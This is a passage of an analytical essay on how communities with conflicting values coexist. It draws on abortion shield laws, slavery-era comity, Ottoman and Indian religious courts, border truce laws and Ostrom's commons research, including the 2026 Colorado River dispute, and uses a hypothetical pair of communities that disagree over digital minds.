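Both groups of states say that *Dobbs* left abortion to them and that the other side refuses to accept this. Steve Marshall, Alabama's attorney general, says Alabama should not have to accept "the death of unborn children" just because outsiders disagree with the state (Califf 2026, *Alabama, Louisiana, and Arkansas Sue New York, California, and Massachusetts*). James says the three plaintiffs want to impose their bans on New York and punish its doctors for providing legal care.

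Supporters and opponents of shield laws disagree partly about where the abortion happens. Opponents say it happens where the patient takes the pills, The 19th reports, while the doctors' defenders emphasise that the prescriber works in a state where her conduct is legal. Choice-of-law rules mostly favour the opponents, because a doctor who posts pills to Louisiana intends them to take effect there. Louisiana therefore has a good claim that its law covers the act, but a weaker claim that New York must help enforce that law, especially through a criminal trial.

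The woman who orders the pills agreed to take them, so whether there is a spillover depends on who else counts as affected. If a fetus has the moral standing that Louisiana gives it, each package can kill an outsider. If it does not, the main outsiders affected are voters whose law no longer works.

Some cases involve a victim whom both sides recognise. The ACLJ points to women whose partners secretly gave them abortion pills. New York has good reason to want such a man caught, but a rule against cooperating could keep investigators from getting records that would help identify him.

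### The conditions that the two conflicts share

| Step | Slavery | Abortion |
|---|---|---|
| States live with the difference | Visitors keep slaves for months in free states; southern courts recognise freedom gained there | From 1970, women travel to New York from states with bans |
| A state withholds its officials' help | Massachusetts closes its jails to slave catchers in 1843 | Ulster County's clerk refuses the Texas judgment in 2025 |
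| A governor refuses to hand over someone who never fled | New York protects an antislavery publisher from Alabama | New York protects Carpenter from Louisiana |
| Both sides look to national institutions | The Fugitive Slave Act and *Dred Scott* | The federal drug regulator and *Louisiana v. New York* |
| Result | Secession and war | Unresolved, with no sign of war |

Compromise is hard to defend when people disagree about whether someone is a victim. Pennsylvania's six-month rule treated the same woman as property in May and as a free person in December. This was a workable courtesy between governments, but it made no sense as a view of her moral status. States compromise more easily when nobody sees a victim who needs rescuing. For example, many states that ban marriage between first cousins still recognise one performed lawfully elsewhere.

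But Americans disagreed about slavery in 1790 and about abortion in 1971, and their courts still mostly cooperated, so disagreement about a victim was not enough to wreck comity. In both conflicts, the disputed conduct then began to cross borders more often and more easily. Steamships and railways carried more owners north and helped more people escape. People who once had to travel for an abortion can now get pills by mail. Crossing would be easier still between Ash and Birch, since a digital mind could flee in minutes and its rescuers could copy it before Ash noticed.

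Officials also lost the option of quietly helping or looking away. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 fined people who obstructed a capture, while Massachusetts punished a judge who carried one out. Today a New York clerk who files a Texas judgment may break New York law, and a doctor who obeys New York law may face prison in Louisiana. Courts on each side enforce these penalties, so in every case someone must choose which law to follow. People in these jobs can sometimes soften a conflict by losing a file or taking their time. If AI agents handled the requests and each community programmed its agents to refuse, that small flexibility would disappear.

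The two sides also fought over the national government, including the post office. Southern politicians who praised states' rights demanded a strong federal law for returning people who had escaped slavery, and the Supreme Court of Wisconsin, a free state, declared that law void. After a mob in Charleston burned antislavery mail in 1835, the postmaster general let southern postmasters withhold such mail.

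The equivalent prize for abortion is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether doctors may prescribe the pills by post. Louisiana has sued it to restore a rule that patients collect them in person. Twenty-one states and 60 members of Congress support the suit, according to the campaign group Alliance Defending Freedom (*21 states, 60 members of Congress support lawsuit challenging FDA*). On the other side, 21 states back the drug makers in New York et al.'s *Brief for States of New York, Arizona, California, Colorado* (2026). In May 2026 the Supreme Court kept the pills available by post while the case continues. The FDA is now reviewing its rules under the Trump administration, and a change could make much of the fight over shield laws irrelevant without changing anyone's mind about abortion.

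Each side therefore defends local choice when it is losing nationally and national rules when it is winning. A shared government can limit a conflict by giving the parties somewhere to argue, but it also lets them hope to win everywhere at once. *Dred Scott* was partly an attempt to settle the slavery question nationally, but it made northerners more afraid of what the Court would do next.

Cooperation failed in both cases, so they cannot show how often communities with these four conditions manage to get along. But the order of events suggests that easy border crossing and penalties for helping are more dangerous than moral disagreement alone.

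### Where the cases differ

The most obvious difference is what crossed the border. Med was in Boston when Massachusetts freed her, so the state was deciding what could happen on its own soil. Shield laws protect people whose acts take effect in another state, so they are closer to the antislavery mail than to *Aves*. If Birch freed a mind that reached its territory, that would resemble *Aves*. If Birch protected hackers who freed minds inside Ash, Ash would have a stronger complaint, even if the moral case for freeing the minds were just as good.

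Enslaved people could also speak for themselves. Dred Scott sued for his freedom, and thousands of others escaped and told northerners what slavery was like. A fetus cannot speak for itself, and people who favour legal abortion deny that it is a person with interests like a woman's. The pregnant woman can speak, and her interests are at stake on any view. Digital minds could resemble Scott or the fetus, depending on how their makers design them.

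The Constitution was clearer on slavery than it is on abortion. It explicitly required states to return people who had escaped from forced labour, so northern states that refused were breaking an agreement they had joined. It does not mention abortion, and *Dobbs* removed the national rule that the Court had read into it. Comity over slavery broke down despite the written agreement, because many northerners came to think that returning people to slavery was worse than breaking it.

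Money and politics made the conflict over slavery harder to contain than the one over abortion. By 1860 the South held nearly four million people in slavery, with a market value of roughly $3 billion, more than the country had invested in railways and factories combined. Southern states also suppressed criticism of slavery at home. States with abortion bans have no comparable wealth at stake, and opponents of the bans can campaign, vote and win office, as Johnson did in Texas. The present breakdown is also narrow, since Texas and New York still honour each other's divorces, debts and most court judgments. Ash would be closer to the old South in one respect, because its main industry depends on the practice Birch wants to end.

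## Communities that share the same territory

Many value communities share territory, unlike Texas and New York. Members of an online community may live in a hundred cities, next door to people who reject its values, so they can have their own law only if it applies based on membership rather than location. Such a system needs rules about who belongs to each community, which matters its law covers, and whose court hears a dispute between members of different communities.

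Suppose Ash and Birch were two communities in the same city, each with its own law for its members. If a man and all his heirs belonged to Ash, Ash's law could divide his estate. But if he left a digital mind to a daughter who had joined Birch, the mind would be property under Ash's law and a person under Birch's.

### The Ottoman communal courts

The Ottoman Empire governed people of several religions in the same towns for centuries. Kuran (2004) explains in *The Economic Ascent of the Middle East's Religious Minorities* that Christians and Jews could use their own courts for most civil matters. These courts dealt mainly with marriage, divorce, custody and inheritance, but could also hear business disputes. Criminal cases went to Islamic courts regardless of the accused's religion.

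Muslims had to use Islamic courts for civil matters too, so any dispute that involved a Muslim went before a kadi, the judge of an Islamic court. Disputes between Christians and Jews also usually went before a kadi, because neither side trusted the other's court to be fair.

Two Christians or two Jews could also take their dispute to a kadi, and either could do so without the other's consent. If a Jewish man died without a will and left a son, traditional Jewish law gave his daughters no inheritance, though the estate had to support them until they grew up or married. Islamic law gave a daughter half as much as a son, so a Jewish daughter had a good reason to go to the kadi. In 1783 a Jewish woman in Damascus sued her male relatives in the Islamic court and won a share of her son's estate.

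Religious leaders sometimes excommunicated people who took cases to Islamic courts, which shut them out of weddings, funerals and worship. Many families gave their daughters some property to keep them from going to those courts, and the communal courts often accepted this. Kuran concludes that the right to switch courts gradually made the minorities' laws more like Islamic law. This change probably benefited the daughters, though it was a loss for anyone who wanted the communities to stay distinct.

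Switching also made business agreements less reliable. If two partners made a contract under Jewish law and later fell out, either could ask a kadi to decide the case under Islamic law. But once a kadi had sealed a contract, nobody could move a dispute over it to another court unless everyone agreed. Traders who wanted a dependable contract therefore had a reason to make it under Islamic law, even with partners of their own religion. In the seventeenth century, Greeks and Armenians in the Anatolian town of Kayseri took financial disputes to the Islamic court about as often, per head, as Turks did.

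Ash and Birch could avoid this problem by letting people choose a law when they make an agreement and requiring the other side's consent to change it later. That rule works better for business partners than for daughters, who never agreed to the inheritance law they were born under.

### Why the minorities grew richer

European businesses gained new advantages in the eighteenth century, including large companies that could outlive their founders, insurance, and courts that gave more weight to written records. Ottoman Christians and Jews could use European law by buying the protection of a foreign consul, which let them take disputes to the consul's court as long as no Muslim was involved. By the end of the century, Austria alone was protecting about 200,000 Ottoman subjects, few of whom had ever been to Austria.

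Muslims had little access to this alternative. Accepting a foreign court would have challenged their duty to live under Islamic law, and consuls did not want to anger the authorities by offering them this option. By 1912 Muslims were 81% of the empire's population but only 15% of the 18,063 local traders important enough for official yearbooks to list by name. Kuran argues that the difference in legal options was a major cause of this gap, which means that a rule meant to favour Islamic courts held back the Muslims who had to use them.

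The timing supports this explanation, because minorities had enjoyed a choice of courts for centuries without pulling far ahead. The geography also fits, since Christian merchants did well in Aleppo, which had consuls, but by the early nineteenth century had achieved little in Damascus, which had none. But foreign protection also cut the tax on imports from 10% to 3%, and consuls could put diplomatic pressure on officials. Minorities got these benefits along with better law, so it is hard to tell how much of their success came from the law.

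In *Was the Middle East's economic descent a legal or political failure?*, Malik finds Kuran's wider account of Islamic law unconvincing because it neglects politics and how rulers enforced the law. A merchant gains little from a good company law if the ruler can seize the company. Under either explanation, though, unequal access to courts could make one group richer than another. If a fast, reliable AI arbitrator were open only to Birch's members, Ash's members might fall behind even if they worked just as hard.

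### India's religious family laws

India has a single system of state courts, but judges apply separate rules on marriage, divorce and inheritance to Hindus, Muslims, Christians and Parsis (Indian Zoroastrians). Criminal law and most commercial law are the same for everyone. Two people of different religions can marry under the Special Marriage Act of 1954, a civil law open to all. However, they normally have to give 30 days' public notice, which gives hostile relatives time to interfere.

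In India, a person who changes religion can also change which marriage law applies to them. Hindu law has banned polygamy throughout the country since 1955, while Muslim law lets a man have up to four wives. In *Sarla Mudgal v. Union of India* (1995), the Supreme Court considered the cases of several Hindu men who had converted to Islam and married again without divorcing their first wives.

One of the first wives, Meena Mathur, had been married for ten years when she learned that her husband had converted to Islam and married Sunita Narula, who had also converted. Narula told the court that he later returned to Hinduism and to his first wife. Narula had remained a Muslim, and said that neither religion's law now protected her.

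The court held that conversion did not end a Hindu marriage. The first wife kept her rights under Hindu law, the husband's second marriage was void, and he could be guilty of bigamy. A similar rule would suit other communities whose members can change their law by joining another group. Someone who leaves Birch for Ash could live by Ash's law from then on but would still owe what he had promised to people in Birch.

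The ruling did not end the practice. In 2008 Chander Mohan, the deputy chief minister of Haryana, converted to Islam and took a second wife. The Law Commission of India's *Preventing Bigamy via Conversion to Islam* (2009) called such conversions a continuing problem and proposed writing the court's rule into statute. The ruling also left polygamy legal for men who had always been Muslims. In a case before the Allahabad High Court (2025), a defence lawyer cited *Sarla Mudgal* to argue that a second marriage is bigamy only if it is void, as it is when a man converts to take a second wife.

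### State codes in 2026

India's constitution directs the state to "endeavour to secure" a uniform civil code, meaning one family law for all citizens. No national government has passed one, but some states now have their own. Uttarakhand's code took effect in January 2025. Gujarat's has received the president's assent, according to Outlook India's *Gujarat Gets President Murmu's Nod For UCC Implementation* (2026), although in early October the state still had to issue the detailed rules. Kannan's *Uniform Civil Code* (2026) considers these two laws and a code for Assam. Vatsa's *One Marriage, One Law?* (2026) reports that Madhya Pradesh has proposed a code that would enforce monogamy and regulate unmarried couples who live together.

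Amit Shah, India's home minister, wants uniform civil codes by 2029 in all 21 states that the governing alliance runs. But Hindustan Times' *BJP’s state-by-state push for UCC raises a key question* (2026) questions how uniform the result would be, since the states' rules differ and tribal communities are exempt. In Gujarat, the exempt tribes made up about 15% of the population at the 2011 census. A family's rights might also change when it moved between states, and courts would then need rules for deciding which state's law applies, a need that religious law had partly avoided.

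Supporters say a common civil code would promote equality between women and men, strengthen national unity and simplify the law (Jethmalani, 2026, *Is UCC A Majoritarian Exercise Or National Necessity, asks Mahesh Jethmalani*). Asaduddin Owaisi, who leads a mainly Muslim party, sees the code as forced sameness and also points to a law that requires official permission before people change their faith (Owaisi, 2026, *A Country Of Over 1.3 Billion People Cannot Be Forced Into Sameness*). Where family law depends on religion, an official who can block a conversion can also decide which family law someone lives under.

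The argument about women's equality is strong against rules that give wives or daughters fewer rights, but those rules could also be changed within each religion's law, without a single code. The activist Zakia Soman has asked the Supreme Court to ban Muslim polygamy and have Muslim family law written into statute. In July 2026 the court asked the government to respond, according to Outlook India's *Supreme Court Seeks Centre Response on Muslim Polygamy Ban Plea* (2026). Such reform would keep separate laws while letting members appeal to a court that their religious leaders do not control.

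### People who fit no group

When law depends on group membership, people who belong to no recognised group may have no suitable law. India deals with this partly by making Hindu law the default. The Hindu Marriage Act covers Buddhists, Jains and Sikhs, and it generally applies to anyone else who is not Muslim, Christian, Parsi or Jewish. An atheist may therefore come under Hindu marriage law unless she marries under the Special Marriage Act, which is civil.

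People can also disagree with their group about whether they still belong. Goolrukh Gupta, a Parsi, married a Hindu under India's civil marriage law and said she had never given up her religion. In 2012 the Gujarat High Court presumed that she had taken her husband's religion and held that her local Parsi trust could keep her out of its temple. The trust later agreed to let her attend her parents' funeral rites.

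Israel kept much of the Ottoman system and has no general civil marriage. Several hundred thousand citizens, many from families that came from the former Soviet Union, have no official religion, so no religious court will marry them. Since 2010, two such citizens have been able to register a partnership with each other, but a citizen with no official religion still cannot marry a Jew inside the country. Many couples marry abroad instead, and Israel registers those marriages.

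A civil law that anyone can choose would solve much of this problem, and would also help people who belong to several online communities with conflicting rules. It would not solve the problem of the inherited digital mind, because Birch could register the mind as a member but Ash would deny that it can be a member of anything. Neither group's law can settle what its members owe to strangers they injure in the street. The Ottoman Empire and India both let family law vary but kept a common criminal law for everyone.

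### Keeping peace without a common court

A kadi could enforce his rulings, but online communities often have no common authority with that power. *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation* (1996), by the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin, shows how groups might still keep the peace. In their model, people know how members of their own group have behaved, but if an outsider cheats them, they can identify only his group.

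In each round, everyone deals with one other person, chosen at random. Two honest people gain 1 each. Someone who cheats an honest partner gains α, which is more than 1, and the partner loses β. If both cheat, they get nothing. Let *p* be the share of dealings with outsiders, and let δ be how much people value the next round compared with this one.

One way to keep the peace is through fear of a feud. Fearon and Laitin call this a spiral equilibrium. After any offence, the two groups stop dealing honestly with each other. If the feud is permanent, someone who cheats gains α − 1 once but loses all future benefits of honest dealing with outsiders. People stay honest if

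α − 1 ≤ *p*δ/(1 − δ)

The alternative is in-group policing, in which each group punishes its own offenders and outsiders carry on as before. Suppose the punishment lasts one round. If the offender is paired with a member of his own group, that person may cheat him, and he has to accept the loss or face another round of punishment. People stay honest with outsiders if

α − 1 ≤ δ(1 − *p*)(1 + β)

The offender will accept his punishment if β is also no larger than the right-hand side. If α is 2, β is 1 and δ is 0.9, fear of a feud works when at least one in nine dealings is with an outsider, and in-group policing works when at least five in nine are inside the group. The threat of a feud therefore has little effect on people who rarely deal with outsiders, and in-group policing has little effect on members who rarely deal with one another.

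Both arrangements can produce perfect peace if nobody makes a mistake, but mistakes do far more damage when groups rely on the threat of a feud. Suppose members of two groups have 2,000 dealings with each other a day, and in one of every 1,000 a late delivery looks like fraud. If the groups rely on feuds, there is an 86% chance that one will start on the first day. Under in-group policing, about two people a day would be punished undeservedly, but everyone else could continue as before. A shorter feud would do less damage than a permanent one but would still punish thousands of people for something they did not do.

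In-group policing works only if the group can find its offenders and is willing to punish them, and if outsiders trust it to do so. It fails if leaders protect their friends, or if the group is so large that members no longer know one another. It also fails when the groups disagree about what counts as an offence. For example, New York will not punish Margaret Carpenter for sending abortion pills to other states, and Birch might not punish someone who copied one of Ash's digital minds to free it.

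### The Anglo-Scottish border

In the sixteenth century, families on both sides of the border between England and Scotland lived partly by stealing cattle from one another, which they called reiving. Leeson (2009) uses their history to argue that even hostile groups can create and enforce a shared law. The border laws, or *Leges Marchiarum*, included several ways to hold people to account:

- Officials called wardens met at "days of truce" to settle complaints, and each was supposed to produce the people whom the other side accused.
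- Where a jury decided a case, the English side chose six Scots and the Scottish side chose six Englishmen.
- A convicted thief could owe three times the value of what he had stolen, and the other side might hold hostages until he paid.
- If someone broke a promise to pay, his victim could shame him in public by carrying a glove on the point of a lance.

The wardens' duty to produce their own people resembles in-group policing. But the hostages and mixed juries suggest that neither side would show restraint on trust alone. The two crowns appointed the wardens and made treaties about the law, so the system was less independent of government than Leeson's term "self-governance" implies. Nobody knows how much raiding the system prevented, but families kept raiding throughout the century.

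One breakdown closely matches a weakness in the model. During a day of truce at Redeswire in 1575, the Scots demanded an English offender, and the English warden, Sir John Forster, said the man had fled. The Scots did not believe him, a fight broke out, and they took Forster prisoner. Forster was warden for almost 35 years and became notorious for corruption, according to Clan Irving's *Border Reivers*, a family-history page. If an honest warden had said the same thing, the Scots would have had more reason to believe him.

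The border laws also worked poorly when a group's leaders supported the offence. In the fourteenth century, a single murder and the Scottish offensive of 1380 both counted as breaches of the truce, although *Approaches to Conflict on the Anglo-Scottish Borders in the late Fourteenth Century* (2014) describes the offensive as full-scale war in all but name. A warden who might hand over a murderer could hardly hand over an army that his own king had tolerated. After James VI of Scotland also became king of England in 1603, he abolished the border laws and cracked down on the reivers, which he could do because he now ruled both sides.

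### What cheap monitoring changes

AI could make in-group policing possible in communities far larger than a border family. Members of an online community with a million people cannot know one another's reputations, but software could check their dealings with outsiders and find those who cheat. It could also prevent some feuds by showing that a late delivery was not an attempt to cheat.

Even an accurate monitor could flag many innocent people. Suppose a community's members have 100,000 dealings with outsiders a day and cheat in 20 of them. A monitor that caught every cheat but wrongly flagged one honest dealing in 1,000 would flag about 120 dealings a day, about 100 of them honest. Anyone accused would still need a fair hearing before any punishment.

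AI could also give outsiders better evidence than Forster's word. Ash and Birch might agree on an AI inspector that they had both tested. It would read Birch's records and report only whether Birch had punished an offender, so Ash would not need to see anyone's private messages. The inspector would be useful only if Birch could not feed it false records, so the two communities might also want deposits from each side that would go to victims if that side failed to act. Like the border hostages, the deposits would give each community a reason to act, but nobody would be locked up.

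Better identification might make some in-group policing unnecessary. If Ash's members could recognise the person who cheated them, they could refuse to deal with that person and keep trusting everyone else in Birch. Online, however, an offender can return under a new name. Communities could prevent this by vouching that each account belongs to a different person, but members would then need their leaders' approval to deal with outsiders.

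Leaders could use the same tools against members who had harmed nobody. Surveillance that stops people from leaving a community could also stop them from reaching an outside court. A Jewish woman in the Ottoman Empire could go to a kadi (an Islamic judge) and face her community's anger afterwards, but leaders able to read her messages could have cut off her income before she got there. Outsiders could make such abuse more likely by rewarding communities for controlling their members, since leaders could then present almost any surveillance as a way to keep the peace.

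These arguments rest on the model and on history, because nobody has yet tested AI policing between such communities. Limiting the monitor to dealings with outsiders would reduce the danger, as would letting members appeal to a court that their leaders do not control. But leaders who run the monitor could quietly extend it beyond those dealings. The woman in Damascus won her share because the kadi was independent of her community and could enforce his decision. A member of an online community spread across a hundred cities would need a court with the same independence and power.

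## Overlapping self-governing bodies and the evidence from shared resources

People who depend on the same river, forest or aquifer have sometimes built courts of this kind, or persuaded an existing court to act as one. They have also set up boards, associations and inspectors, each with its own territory and task. Polycentric governance is rule by many partly independent decision-making bodies of different sizes that take account of one another. Under this system, Ash and Birch could keep their own laws, manage their river through a joint board, and join fifty other communities in a larger body that checks shared software for security flaws.

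### Many governments in one city

In the 1950s a large American city could contain hundreds of towns, school districts and water districts with overlapping borders. Reformers called this a "crazy-quilt pattern" and wanted a single metropolitan government. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) called this ideal "Gargantua" and argued against it. Vincent Ostrom was a political scientist, and Charles Tiebout was an economist who had modelled how people sort themselves among towns.

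They argued that no single size of government suits every service. Separate towns can create a larger body just to deal with smog. The towns can also compete over some services and buy others from one another. From 1954, for example, the new city of Lakewood bought most of its services, including policing, from Los Angeles County.

Vincent Ostrom later repeated in *Polycentricity* that the centres of decision must be formally independent. A system in which a central government lends powers to towns and can take them back does not qualify. Oates's decentralization theorem concerns which level of government is best for each service, but in a polycentric system several bodies may work on the same problem. They may correct one another's mistakes or obstruct one another.

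### The eight design principles

The best evidence on which of these happens comes from common-pool resources, which are hard to keep people from using and which each user depletes. Suppose ten towns pump from one aquifer. Pumping another unit of water is worth $100 to the town that does it, but it lowers the water table and does $300 of damage, shared equally by all ten towns. The town bears only $30 of that, so it gains $70. If every town does the same, each gains $100, bears $300 of damage and ends up $200 worse off.

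For a long time, the usual remedies were government control or private ownership. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who was married to Vincent, showed in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that users have often found another way. She compared groups that had managed a resource for generations, such as Swiss herders and Spanish irrigators, with groups that had failed. The successful groups had very different rules, but she identified eight design principles that most of them followed:

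1. Clear boundaries establish who may use the resource and where it ends. Members who hold back know that strangers will not take what they leave.
2. The rules fit local conditions, and members' benefits are in proportion to what they contribute. People who think the arrangement is fair have less reason to cheat.
3. Most people whom the rules affect can help change them. They can fix a bad rule instead of evading it.
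4. Monitors watch the resource and its users, and are users themselves or answer to them. Cheats are more likely to get caught, and honest members can see that others are complying too.
5. Penalties start small and rise for serious or repeated offences. A first offender can easily return to good standing, while a persistent one loses more than he gains.
6. Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply. Someone who broke a rule by mistake can explain before others start breaking it in return.
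7. Outside governments accept the users' right to make rules. Otherwise a cheat can escape punishment by appealing to an official who doesn't recognise those rules.
8. Where the resource is part of a larger system, small bodies sit inside larger ones. This makes it harder for one group to gain by passing its costs to the next.

Good monitoring allows mild penalties. A town that secretly pumps an extra unit gains $70, so to deter cheating, a fine has to cost it at least that much on average. If its neighbours catch one cheat in ten, the fine must be at least $700. If they catch nine in ten, $78 is enough, and a town that made an honest mistake can afford to pay it.

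Trust also matters. In laboratory experiments that Ostrom described in her Nobel lecture, people overharvested a shared resource less when they could talk to one another, even though nothing they said was binding. Standard game theory predicts that such talk makes no difference.

The eighth principle, nesting, deals most directly with relations between groups. A village could have clear boundaries, honest monitors and fair hearings and still leave the village downstream without water. In Valencia, farmers on each of the main canals from the river Turia choose their own officials. Those officials meet every Thursday as a water court, and they decide together when to start using the drought rules, so no canal can decide on its own to ignore a drought.

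In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) distinguish vertical links, between user groups and a larger government, from horizontal links, between the groups themselves. They think Ostrom had vertical links in mind, but they would count both. Ash and Birch have no government above them, so they would have to start with horizontal links.

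### The Los Angeles groundwater basins

In *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom (2010) describes her graduate research on California's water suppliers as formative. She studied the aquifers under greater Los Angeles, where users had been pumping water faster than rain replaced it.

California law encouraged groundwater users to race each other to pump. Landowners had the first claim to water for use on their own land, but a city could gain a firm right by openly taking water for five years from a basin that had none to spare. Nobody knew how much water each basin could supply, and courts would judge competing claims by past use, so anyone who cut back might lose their right to someone who had kept pumping.

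In 1937 Pasadena, the largest user of the Raymond Basin, sued the neighbouring city of Alhambra and about 30 other users. The judge asked the state's water engineers to investigate. Their report, finished in 1943, found that users were pumping about 29,400 acre-feet a year from a basin that could sustain 21,900. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.) Once the users had the same figures, all but one agreed to cut their pumping in the same proportion. The judge imposed the agreement on the holdout too, and California's Supreme Court upheld it in 1949.

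West Basin had a harder problem, because seawater was seeping into wells near the coast. Three water suppliers went to court in 1945, in a case that grew to include about 500 users. The engineers thought pumping had to fall by about two-thirds, to 30,000 acre-feet. The users would not accept such a deep cut, so they negotiated a smaller one. Each agreed to pump less only once users with about 80% of the water rights had signed, so nobody risked cutting back alone. The final judgment, in 1961, allowed about 64,000 acre-feet, which was still more than the amount that naturally flowed back into the basin.

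The users needed a larger body to make up the difference. In 1959 voters created a district covering West Basin and neighbouring Central Basin, which charges for pumping and spends the money on replenishing the groundwater. The county injects fresh water along the coast to keep seawater out. Central Basin's users had watched West Basin's long court case and settled their own in under four years.

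The users worked out these arrangements themselves, rather than the judges. The lawsuits gave them a trusted investigation, a list of everyone with a claim, a reason to settle before a judge imposed something worse, and a way to bind anyone who refused to settle. Each year afterwards, an official called a watermaster published how much each user had pumped, so users could check their neighbours' figures and return to court if someone took too much.

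They also had an advantage that most groups lack, because an aqueduct had been bringing in water from the Colorado River since 1941 and users could replace much of the groundwater they gave up. They saved their aquifers partly by relying on a river that other people needed too.

### How well the principles have held up

Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 studies that tested the principles, whether or not the researchers mentioned Ostrom. They rated each study's support for the principles from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.73. The nine studies that argued mainly from theory were more critical than those based on fieldwork, averaging only 2.33.

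They also examined 77 individual cases, recording whether each principle was present and whether the group managed its resource successfully over the long term. They split three of the principles into two parts each. Many cases lacked information on some principles, so each row of this table covers a different set of cases.

| Principle | Successes where present | Successes where absent |
|---|---|---|
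| Clear boundaries around users | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| Rules fit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users can help change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Monitors are present | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Graduated penalties | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
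| Cheap ways to settle disputes | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| Outside recognition of users' rules | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Nesting in larger bodies | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

Every principle was associated with success more often than with failure. The evidence was weakest for nesting, where the difference could more easily be due to chance. Value communities need to know how groups can get along with one another, but the strongest evidence is about how a single group can govern itself.

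Monitors who answered to the users did much better than monitors in general. In one forest in Nepal, for example, each household helped pay the guards, and users supervised them. In another, local authorities paid the guards, users did not supervise them, and people were starting to take too much wood. AI can make monitoring very cheap, but a monitor that reports only to a distant company or to a community's leaders may not bring the same benefit.

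These comparisons can't prove that the principles caused success. Cox and colleagues cite a study of 95 Indian forests where the guarded forests were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards when a forest was already in trouble. Researchers who know that a group succeeded may also be more likely to describe its rules as clear and fair.

A randomised trial gives better evidence of causation. In *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts* (2021), Tara Slough, Daniel Rubenson and colleagues encouraged 400 communities in six countries to start monitoring a shared resource, and compared them with 347 others. Most of the 400 adopted regular monitoring within the year. People in those communities used the resource less and were more satisfied with its management, though both effects were modest. Monitoring can therefore help even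 when outsiders suggest it, but it is not enough on its own.

The right mixture also depends on the resource. Jacopo Baggio and colleagues analysed 69 cases in *Explaining success and failure in the commons* (2016). Clear rules about membership mattered most for resources that move, such as tuna, while monitoring mattered more for those that stay put, such as forests. Rules that fit local conditions and proportionality mattered for both. Software moves very easily, which suggests that communities sharing it would need to be especially clear about who may use and change it.

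### California's Central Valley

The Los Angeles settlements did not spread to the farms of California's Central Valley. For most of the twentieth century, landowners there could pump as much groundwater as they liked without reporting it. Near the town of Mendota, the ground sank by more than eight metres between 1925 and 1977 as the aquifer beneath it emptied. The valley had thousands of pumpers instead of hundreds, their incomes depended on the water, and they had no cheap replacement for it. A lawsuit involving all of them would have been very expensive.

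The state intervened with the Sustainable Groundwater Management Act of 2014. Local agencies now write plans for bringing the most overdrawn basins into balance by 2040, and the state can take over if a plan is inadequate. This arrangement of local rules inside a larger system is close to Ostrom's principles. In 2023 the state rejected the plans for six basins in the valley, and in 2024 it put one of them, Tulare Lake, on probation. Local farmers challenged the decision in court.

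The local agencies given power over the water do not represent everyone who needs it. Irrigation districts and large farms strongly influence many of them, while families who rely on shallow household wells may have no seat. The Water Foundation, a charity, estimated in 2020 that the first plans could leave between 4,000 and 12,000 household wells partly or completely dry by 2040. An agency can meet its target by stopping the water table from falling further, even if the level it chooses is below the bottom of a neighbour's well.

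### The Great Barrier Reef

A system can also stop working well while keeping all its parts. Australia created a marine park on the Great Barrier Reef in 1975. Over the following decades, the national and Queensland governments, scientists, fishers, farmers, tourist companies and Indigenous groups built a dense set of arrangements to protect the reef. Tiffany Morrison traced the history of these arrangements in *Evolving polycentric governance of the Great Barrier Reef* (2017), using interviews, organisational records and economic data.

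The system looked robust by 2011, but Morrison found at least ten types of change from 2005 onwards that affected how it worked. Some were deliberate, and others came from changes in its surroundings, such as a mining boom. The system had become less effective, but this was hard to see because it had so many organisations and agreements. Counting committees is therefore a poor way to judge whether Ash and Birch have a spillover under control.

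A marine heatwave in 2016 also killed about 30% of the reef's corals. The local bodies could limit fishing and fertiliser runoff from farms, but they had no power over global carbon emissions.

### The Colorado River

The Colorado River, which helped Los Angeles save its aquifers, is now in serious trouble. Its governance includes local water districts, state agencies, tribal rights, a compact between states, a treaty with Mexico and a federal agency that runs the dams. The 1922 compact allots 7.5 million acre-feet a year to the upper basin (Colorado, Utah, Wyoming and New Mexico) and the same to the lower basin (California, Arizona and Nevada). The treaty allots Mexico another 1.5 million. But over the past seven years the natural flow at the point that divides the two basins has averaged only 10.3 million acre-feet, 32% below its twentieth-century average, according to the Colorado River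 Research Group's *Colorado River Insights, 2026* (2026).

For two decades, the states covered much of the gap by draining the river's two largest reservoirs. *The West’s moment of reckoning is here on the Colorado River* (Snider, 2026) describes how they then spent most of three years trying to write new 20-year rules, during one of the driest periods on record. The federal government had paid users more than $1 billion to take less water, which bought time but did not change how much each claimed. In August, CalMatters' *Band-Aid, not a cure* (2026) reported that no state, agency or official had shown the power or the will to break the deadlock.

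Later that month the federal government stepped in. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026) announces a ten-year framework and operating rules for the first two years. The states' old agreements ended on 1 October (Winslow, 2026, *The states' agreements for the Colorado River have expired. What happens next?*).

Nevada sued at once. Its annual allocation of 300,000 acre-feet could fall by up to 213,556, or 71%, according to *Nevada sues Interior over cuts to 'already meager' Colorado River water allocation* (Heath, 2026). Rothberg (2026) points out in *The Colorado River enters the courts* that Nevada had been the state most committed to negotiation. The Las Vegas area gets 90% of its drinking water from the river and has already cut its consumption by roughly 40% in two decades.

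Arizona, which faces the deepest near-term cuts, joined the suit in October (Heath 2026, *'Drawing a line in the sand'*). In November the federal government asked for more time to respond (Klepp 2026, *Federal government seeks more time to respond to Arizona's Colorado River lawsuit*). The Colorado River Research Group's December report concludes that court decisions have replaced bargaining between the states.

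The basin had plenty of nested bodies, so a lack of them can't explain the failure. One cause is that the compact promises fixed amounts of water, which leaves the states to fight over who absorbs a shortage. In Pasadena's settlement, by contrast, everyone took the same proportional cut. The irrigation communities of New Mexico's Taos Valley share water by landholding in normal years, but in a drought they first make sure each member has enough to survive.

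Some states were also likely to fare better than others without a deal. Bolster (2026) explains in *Federal plan makes steep Colorado River water cuts* that the federal plan cuts supplies to the lower basin but leaves reductions in the upper basin voluntary. If upper-basin states expected such a plan, they had little reason to offer compulsory cuts.

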